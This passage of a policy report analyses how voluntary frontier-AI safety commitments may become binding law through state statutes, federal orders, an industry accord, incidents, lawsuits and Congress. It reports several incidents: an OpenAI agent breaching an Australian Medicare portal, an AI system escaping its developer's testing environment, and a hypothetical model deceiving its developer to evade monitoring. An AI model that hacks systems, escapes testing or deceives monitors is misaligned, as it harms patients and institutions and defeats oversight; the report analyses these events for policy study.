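Outsiders can't always easily tell even which companies are covered. CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that identified only three models above 10²⁶ operations as of May 2026, made by xAI and OpenAI. The true number is probably higher, since developers rarely publish how much computing power they use. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, for example, lists Anthropic among the companies that the Illinois law covers. From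 January 2027, a California agency must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and must consider whether outsiders can verify who meets them.

Lawyers disagree about how far the three laws amount to a common rule. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them substantially harmonized and a de facto national standard, while *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes New York's law as another unique state standard. The first description seems more accurate for the central duty. A developer could write one detailed framework for all three states, report incidents by the shortest deadline and hire an auditor for Illinois. Separate filings, fees and future New York regulations will still add work.

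### Can a developer lower its own standard?

Suppose a company's framework says it will not release a model that scores above 20 on a test of biological weapons knowledge unless it adds special safeguards. If its new model scores 30 and the company releases it without the safeguards, the company violates SB 53 and could owe up to $1 million. Critics of self-written frameworks object that a developer can weaken its commitments by publishing a new policy.

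But if the company first raises the limit to 40, the same release complies with its framework. SB 53 requires it to publish the changed framework and a justification within 30 days. The attorney general can sue if the justification is false or misleading, but cannot reject it for being a bad reason. Because the 30 days run from the change, the public might not learn of the new limit until after the release. The report that accompanies the model must at least summarize the company's risk assessment and its results.

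A developer can also write a framework that lets it relax its safeguards later without breaking or even revising the document. In April 2025, before any of the state laws took effect, OpenAI added a clause to its framework saying that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

SB 53's penalties offer limited protection. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest companies under its main duties, which have revenue just above $500 million. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, it is 0.01%. The EU Act could fine that larger company up to 3% of revenue, or $300 million. European developers' own policies also matter less, because the Act requires them to assess and reduce serious risks. A company that raised its limit from 20 to 40 might still have to convince the AI Office that the model was safe enough.

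Audits do not fully resolve the objection either. In the dispute over outside evaluation in the EU code, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argued that companies should not "grade their own homework". Under the Illinois law, an outside auditor assesses the company, but the company still writes much of the standard it is audited against.

Defenders of the disclosure laws reply that legislators do not yet know enough to set good limits, and that published frameworks and incident reports will provide evidence for later rules. SB 53 partly reflects this reasoning, since its findings call for a "robust and transparent evidence environment" and accept that further legislation may be needed for smaller developers. From 2027, California officials must report each year on the incidents they have reviewed. New York's office must do the same from 2028 and can recommend changes to the state's act.

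This reply is somewhat persuasive. If several developers raise their limits shortly before releasing new models, for example, legislators will have good evidence that voluntary limits do not hold. Without a disclosure law, they might never learn of the changes.

Disclosure may still produce evidence that is hard to use. Companies can choose different tests and thresholds, so their results may not be comparable, which was also a problem with the EU's first disinformation code. They may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, and the annual incident reports will not name the companies. Good evidence does not guarantee action either, as England's sugar programme showed. New York is best placed to respond, because its new office can demand more information without another statute. But the office may not be able to set a maximum level of risk, since legislators removed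 the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

### New voluntary instruments from Washington

While states passed statutes, the federal government added voluntary arrangements. On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that told agencies to design a voluntary testing framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have advanced enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

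Obligation is low because developers can decline to take part. The order also says that its section on frontier models does not authorize any mandatory licence or approval before release. Precision is low because the benchmark is classified. The order also defines no standard for designating a model and sets no deadlines for the government's response, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The administration finalized the framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

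Delegation is medium because government experts can test a model, but the order gives them no power to stop its release. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) emphasizes how much institutional machinery the order creates despite being voluntary in form. Officials who have run tests for several years would find it easier to administer a mandatory system if Congress ever required one.

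The federal government has used binding export controls alongside voluntary measures. On 12 June, according to CSIS, it issued a directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The directive did not turn a safety code into law.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes much of its text. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of control:

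- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives the auditors' reports

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Obligation is therefore low. Precision is medium, because outsiders with the facts could agree on whether a company had hired an auditor, but not on whether its controls were "robust". Delegation is also medium because the auditor comes from outside, but that score is generous, since the company chooses the auditor and the accord directs the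 findings to the board rather than the public.

According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. Their position is more open to legislation than the June order, which rules out using its own provisions to create a licensing system. But it is much weaker than the German coalition's promise on supply chains, because it includes no test, date or duty to propose a bill.

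The accord could still gain some legal force through state laws. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and all three state laws rely on developers' frameworks, which can include such standards. California and New York expressly require developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". If the companies agreed on a test for unintended hacking and a developer wrote it into its framework, the developer would be legally required to run the test until it changed the framework.

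Both states also allow officials to accept federal guidance in place of their own incident-reporting rules, provided it is at least as strict. A developer that chose to report under the federal guidance would then violate state law by failing to follow it. Federal soft law on incidents could therefore become binding without action by Congress.

Such links would matter because the accord covers some conduct that the state reporting duties probably don't. Suppose a model under test breaks into a hospital's computers and copies patient records, but nobody is hurt. California's definition of a critical safety incident generally requires death, injury or a catastrophe on the scale of $1 billion in damage. The main exception is for a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Without such deception, the developer would probably not have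 to report the break-in under SB 53. The accord's signatories promised controls to prevent this kind of hacking, but gave no public official the power to enforce that promise.

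## Which triggers are visible for frontier AI

By December 2026 the EU and three American states had binding rules for developers of frontier AI, while the US federal government still relied on voluntary arrangements. The order of events helps show what triggered these rules, since an incident in July 2026 cannot have caused a law that a governor signed in 2025.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 |
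| July 2025 | US Senate rejects a ten-year ban on state AI laws |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 |
| December 2025 | New York enacts the RAISE Act |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts the release of its Mythos model |
| June 2026 | Trump orders a voluntary testing framework; an OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal, though Australia's government learns of it only in September |
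| July 2026 | Illinois enacts SB 315; House members introduce the FRONTIER Act |
| 11 September 2026 | Reuters reports on a Senate draft |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord |
| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win both chambers of Congress, which they will control from 3 January 2027 |

### Did a Senate draft produce the White House accord?

The threat account predicts that firms will adopt a code when they expect a more burdensome law. Events in September 2026 seem at first to fit this prediction well. On 11 September, the Reuters report *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) described a bill that senators were negotiating for the most advanced models. Developers would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the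 release of models it considered unsafe, and companies could challenge its decision in federal court. Eighteen days later, six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which has no penalties.

However, the bill's prospects had worsened by the time they signed. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), negotiators had still not published a text by 14 September. On the morning of the accord, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs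 the Senate Commerce Committee, said the committee could not vote on a bill until after the election.

Companies may instead have been thinking about the next Congress. Three days after the signing, Gold (2026) wrote in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were bracing for Democratic control.

The accord also requires so little that even a small chance of legislation could explain why companies signed it. Suppose a law that let the government block releases would cost a company 100, while the accord costs it 2 in auditors' fees and staff time. If signing prevented the law, it would be worthwhile for any company that thought the law had more than a 2% chance of passing without the accord. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of how likely the companies thought legislation was.

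The rival explanation is that the year's incidents drove the accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. The accord's text supports this reading, since it calls for controls that stop models from hacking other systems, as AI agents had been doing that summer. By contrast, the examples of risks that a Senate aide gave Reuters were nuclear and biological weapons. The accord also contains nothing like the bill's power to block a release.

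But the incidents were also putting pressure on the Senate. Another Reuters story, republished by Ya Libnan as *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), links the growing alarm to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, who said people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. AI-related stocks then fell after leaders of some of the largest companies called for slower development. If these events prompted both the bill and the accord, that would explain why the two appeared within weeks of each other, even if neither caused the other.

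The president's position further weakens the threat explanation, because companies had little to fear from a Senate bill if they expected him to veto it. Duball calls the accord a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump continued to oppose. In November, Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

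Some politicians treated the accord as a reason not to legislate. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, praised the industry's principles on the day of the signing but did not commit to any bill. Trump's adviser David Sacks also presented the accord as proof that companies were accepting responsibility. Two chief executives who signed it, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, instead called it a start.

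Events in the spring of 2026 are better evidence that a threat worked. After Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, the White House briefly considered reviewing the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, said the administration was studying an order to make sure that such models were "proven safe" first. CSIS records that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in the same period. The White House could act without a vote, so its threat was more credible than the senators'. But Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements, so companies may also have had other reasons to accept testing. In June the president made the new framework voluntary.

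Companies also responded to possible state laws. While California and New York were debating their bills in 2025, Anthropic published a proposed disclosure framework that it said was meant to inform legislators. A firm that expects legislation has good reason to propose a version it can accept. Anthropic may equally have wanted a law to bind competitors that did less on safety.

### Three incidents in 2026

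A crisis can turn a voluntary code into law if people see a harm, blame it on a gap in self-regulation and keep paying attention until legislation passes. The first major incident of 2026 was a warning rather than a harm. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help. An attacker with the same ability could have broken into many business and hospital computers.

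The government responded to the incident with the June order, which created a new voluntary arrangement. Officials had discussed a binding rule but did not adopt one. CSIS interprets the White House's hesitation over mandatory review as a sign that its opposition to regulation has limits.

The second incident was a breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The hack involved OpenAI's models, and Duball credits it with starting the latest push for safety measures. Representative Erin Houchin was probably referring to it on 23 July when she said that an AI system had escaped from its developer's testing environment that week.

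In the third, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the breach to June, but the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay also shows how a company can postpone a crisis, because legislators could not respond to the breach until they knew about it.

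None of these incidents can explain why California and New York legislated, since both states enacted their laws in 2025. They are also unlikely to explain most of the Illinois law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the Illinois bill as passed and awaiting signature in June, before either breach was widely known. Mythos came early enough to have influenced the final votes in Illinois, but the bill's central duty closely followed the laws in the other two states.

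The incidents did more to put binding rules on the federal agenda. Houchin cited the July escape in support of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier AI that she and five colleagues introduced that day. The sponsors had released an earlier version in June, so they had not written the bill in response to the escape. As with American auditing rules before Enron, reformers had a text ready when an incident drew attention to the problem.

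Critics also began to blame self-regulation. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed security concerns that staff raised months before the Hugging Face breach. Two weeks earlier, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups had argued that the summer's incidents showed why companies should not set their own safety rules. The coalition asked the Senate for mandatory standards and independent audits.

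Public attention to AI lasted until the November election, although safety was only part of the reason. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters considered AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Many were worried about data centers' electricity use. A legislator could respond to those voters with a bill on power prices that did nothing about dangerous models.

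The kind of crisis most likely to lead to legislation is one that severely harms a large group of people, and no known AI incident has done that yet. Democratic senator Brian Schatz said in September that the Senate should return to Washington if a catastrophic event happens before the election. Ed Mills, a policy analyst quoted in Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), thinks a crisis could build enough support to overcome presidential opposition. Both are describing a hypothetical incident worse than any in 2026.

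### Private scores without an official monitor

Poor compliance is most likely to lead to law when a government has set a target and a deadline, appointed a monitor with access to the facts, and announced what will happen if firms fall short. The voluntary commitments on frontier AI lack most of these features, and outsiders have had to measure compliance.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on the eight commitments of 2023, including Apple, which joined in 2024. It gives credit only for publicly disclosed conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%.

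The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%. A zero does not prove that a company had poor security, because the study measures how well outsiders can verify the commitments, not whether companies kept them. Companies have good reason to keep some defences secret, and a careful company that published nothing would score the same as a careless one.

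The Seoul commitments of 2024 were easier to check in one respect, because they set a deadline for publishing a safety framework. Project Midas's tracker gave Anthropic a B– and other leading developers a C or worse. These grades combine a fairly objective test, whether the company published on time, with judgments about the framework's quality, so a company can meet the deadline and still get a low grade for a weak framework.

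The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, graded safety practices more broadly in its 2025 AI Safety Index. Only three of the seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. The index relied partly on what companies chose to report. Companies can also easily dismiss a bad grade by pointing out that the institute advocates strict regulation.

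No official body appears to monitor whether companies keep the White House, Seoul or September 2026 commitments. CAISI tests models under its agreements with developers, but these tests measure what a model can do, not whether its developer has kept its promises. The EU's AI Office supervises companies' duties under the AI Act, and California officials can act when a developer breaks its own published framework. They might enforce some of the same promises, but only once a company has a legal duty to keep them. The White House did not promise to legislate if companies break the September accord.

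The private scores could still have had an indirect influence. Rishi Bommasani, who worked on the 2025 study, also co-wrote the report on frontier AI policy that California's governor commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. That report recommended more transparency and outside evaluation, two remedies for the problem the study documented. California legislators also cited incomplete and inconsistent reporting as a reason for SB 53. This doesn't show that any score changed a vote, and Bommasani might have recommended the same measures without the study.

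### State laws and the offer of preemption

Differing state laws can lead companies to ask for one national law to replace them. Only part of this sequence is visible for frontier AI. Three states have enacted similar duties, and Michigan and Massachusetts have been considering comparable bills.

CSIS thinks this similarity probably came from the same companies, researchers and campaign groups advising several governments at once, rather than from the EU exporting its rules. Bengio, for instance, supported SB 1047 in California and then led work on risk reduction for the EU code. State legislators also coordinated their bills, and some copied definitions from one another. Laws can therefore spread even if no company finds it convenient to follow the strictest rule everywhere.

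Because the three state laws are so similar, companies have less reason to want preemption than carmakers did in the 1960s. They may care more about future state laws. A national law would protect them from one that banned dangerous releases, as New York's original bill would have done.

Republicans first tried to displace state AI laws without offering much in exchange. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. Quinlan (2025) reported another attempt that November in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. In December, an executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. Illinois passed its law in 2026 despite these threats.

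Federal legislators have since offered something closer to the bargain that carmakers accepted. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined frontier safety duties like those in the state laws with a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. FPF compared it with the state laws and found that it was stricter in some respects and weaker in others:

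- A licensed outside organization would audit large developers within a year of enactment and every six months after that, compared with once a year in Illinois.
- Auditors would judge whether a developer's measures against catastrophic risk were adequate, in addition to whether it had complied with the law.
- Developers might have to report some incidents that caused no actual harm, but the definition left out models that use deception to evade monitoring.
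- Fines could reach $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation, while New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of this draft. Representative Jay Obernolte's office writes in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that the bill would vary developers' duties by size and create a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risk. A press release collected by Capitol Releases adds that companies would report serious incidents to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to committees the day it was introduced and that it was still pending there in September.

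Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service, with the full text to follow. The revision came after the election, when Trahan's party knew it would control the House committees that had not advanced the first version.

Supporters of regulation disagree about how much state power to give up. The coalition letter published by ARI asks Congress to set a minimum standard and let states go further. One signatory, the consumer group Public Knowledge, also supports the FRONTIER Act, which combines audits with some preemption of state law. The group may think the audits are worth the preemption, or it may hope to change the preemption terms later. The bill's compromise has more support than the ban on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025.

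Preemption has shaped federal proposals but has not yet produced a federal law. Evidence that companies themselves started the process is also limited. OpenAI publicly called for licensing of powerful models in 2023, before any state had a frontier safety law, so a patchwork of state laws cannot explain that request.

### Lawsuits and the Federal Trade Commission

The Hugging Face breach led to a class action against OpenAI. Duball reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed it in a San Francisco court under California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by pointing out that its system acted autonomously.

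This suit relies on a law against computer misuse, so the court could decide it without ruling on any safety pledge. If the plaintiffs win, developers will have a strong financial reason to stop their agents from breaking into other systems, whether or not they signed the accord. Voluntary standards might matter more in a later negligence case. If an agent damaged a hospital's records and the agent's developer had never hired an outside auditor, the hospital could cite the accord as evidence that careful developers use auditors.

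The FTC could give companies' promises legal force more directly by using its power to act against deception. In October 2026 the agency confirmed it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. It had begun the investigation that summer and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

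Any order would bind only the company that had misled consumers. The agency has announced no findings, so it is unclear whether the investigation concerns broken safety promises or ordinary matters such as privacy.

Companies have begun to treat lawsuits as a serious risk. Anthropic's IPO prospectus warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of uncertainty about which laws apply. A company in that position might welcome a statute that defined its duties and capped its liability, as tobacco companies did in 1997. There is little sign of such a statute so far, and proposals in Congress would mostly increase liability. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for people to sue developers, and Trahan plans a bill to clarify that companies can be responsible when their systems act harmfully.

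### The SB 1047 veto and the milder law that followed

California came close to a much stricter law in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, and would have placed duties on computing cluster operators and auditors. The bill faced significant opposition from industry. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and commissioned the policy report that appeared in June 2025.

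State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, then sponsored SB 53. It imposed duties only on developers, dropped the shutdown requirement and made outside evaluation optional. Newsom signed it a year after vetoing SB 1047. The sequence is close to what veto player theory predicts, since a legislator who needs the governor's approval has to offer a bill the governor prefers to no law.

The change from preventing dangerous conduct to disclosing it addressed the industry's complaints more directly than Newsom's. His stated reason for the veto does not explain the change very well. He argued that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller models might be equally dangerous. Yet SB 53 also concentrates on large models, and its main duties cover only developers with high revenue. Legislators considered having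 the attorney general propose ways to manage risks from smaller developers, but dropped the provision.

The New York governor insisted on removing the ban on unreasonably risky releases, which had a similar result. These two cases suggest that governors had more influence on how much the laws require than on whether the states legislated.

In Congress, opponents have been able to stop bills altogether. On 29 September Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board that could set enforceable standards. The bill would have required frontier developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Warner used a procedure that needs unanimous consent, so Cruz's objection alone blocked it. Cruz said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power. He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork"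 of state laws.

Josh Hawley, another Republican senator, disagreed with Cruz and called the same day for mandatory testing before release. But party leaders decide which bills get a vote, so his support alone cannot bring a bill to the floor.

### What changes in January 2027

When Democrats take control of Congress on 3 January 2027, they will be able to choose which bills reach committee and floor votes, and to subpoena documents and witnesses. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the investigations of AI companies that Democrats have promised. Sworn testimony could supply the evidence that private graders lack on voluntary commitments.

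AI safety has become an issue in the contest to lead the Senate. A letter published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) asked both candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, to have a plan for regulation on their first day. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026) reports that Van Hollen responded with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the risks they create.

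The change of control removes only some of the obstacles. According to Hickenlooper's letter, Democrats could hold up to 56 of the Senate's 100 seats. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate, so even a united party would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which in a full Senate means 67 votes, including at least 11 Republicans. Democrats could instead attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year, which would make a veto more damaging for Trump.

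A deal with Trump on a federal statute is conceivable, because his administration's legislative recommendations of March 2026 called for a light national framework that would preempt state AI laws. But a weak statute would be unattractive to many Democrats, who would lose the protections in existing state laws and get little in return. Both sides would have to prefer the same bill to leaving the state laws in place, and one strict enough for Democrats may be too strict for Trump.

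The table rates how well the evidence up to December 2026 supports a role for each trigger and for the veto points that work against the triggers.

| Trigger | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative threat | Companies accepted voluntary testing while the White House considered mandatory review. The September accord followed a Senate draft, but talks on it had stalled and incidents offer a rival explanation. | Moderate for voluntary codes, weak for binding law |
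| Crisis | Incidents in 2026 added to pressure for federal bills and voluntary arrangements. California and New York had already legislated. | Moderate for federal proposals, weak for existing state laws |
| Measured noncompliance | Private groups gave many companies low scores. No official monitor or promised consequence exists for the voluntary commitments. | Weak |
| Harmonization | Three states have similar laws, and federal bills combine safety duties with preemption. | Moderate for federal proposals, with no statute yet |
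| Litigation | A class action and an FTC investigation are under way, and neither has produced a known ruling on a voluntary code. | Weak so far |
| Veto points, which work against hardening | A milder law followed the SB 1047 veto. Cruz blocked Warner's bill, and Trump could veto others. | Strong |
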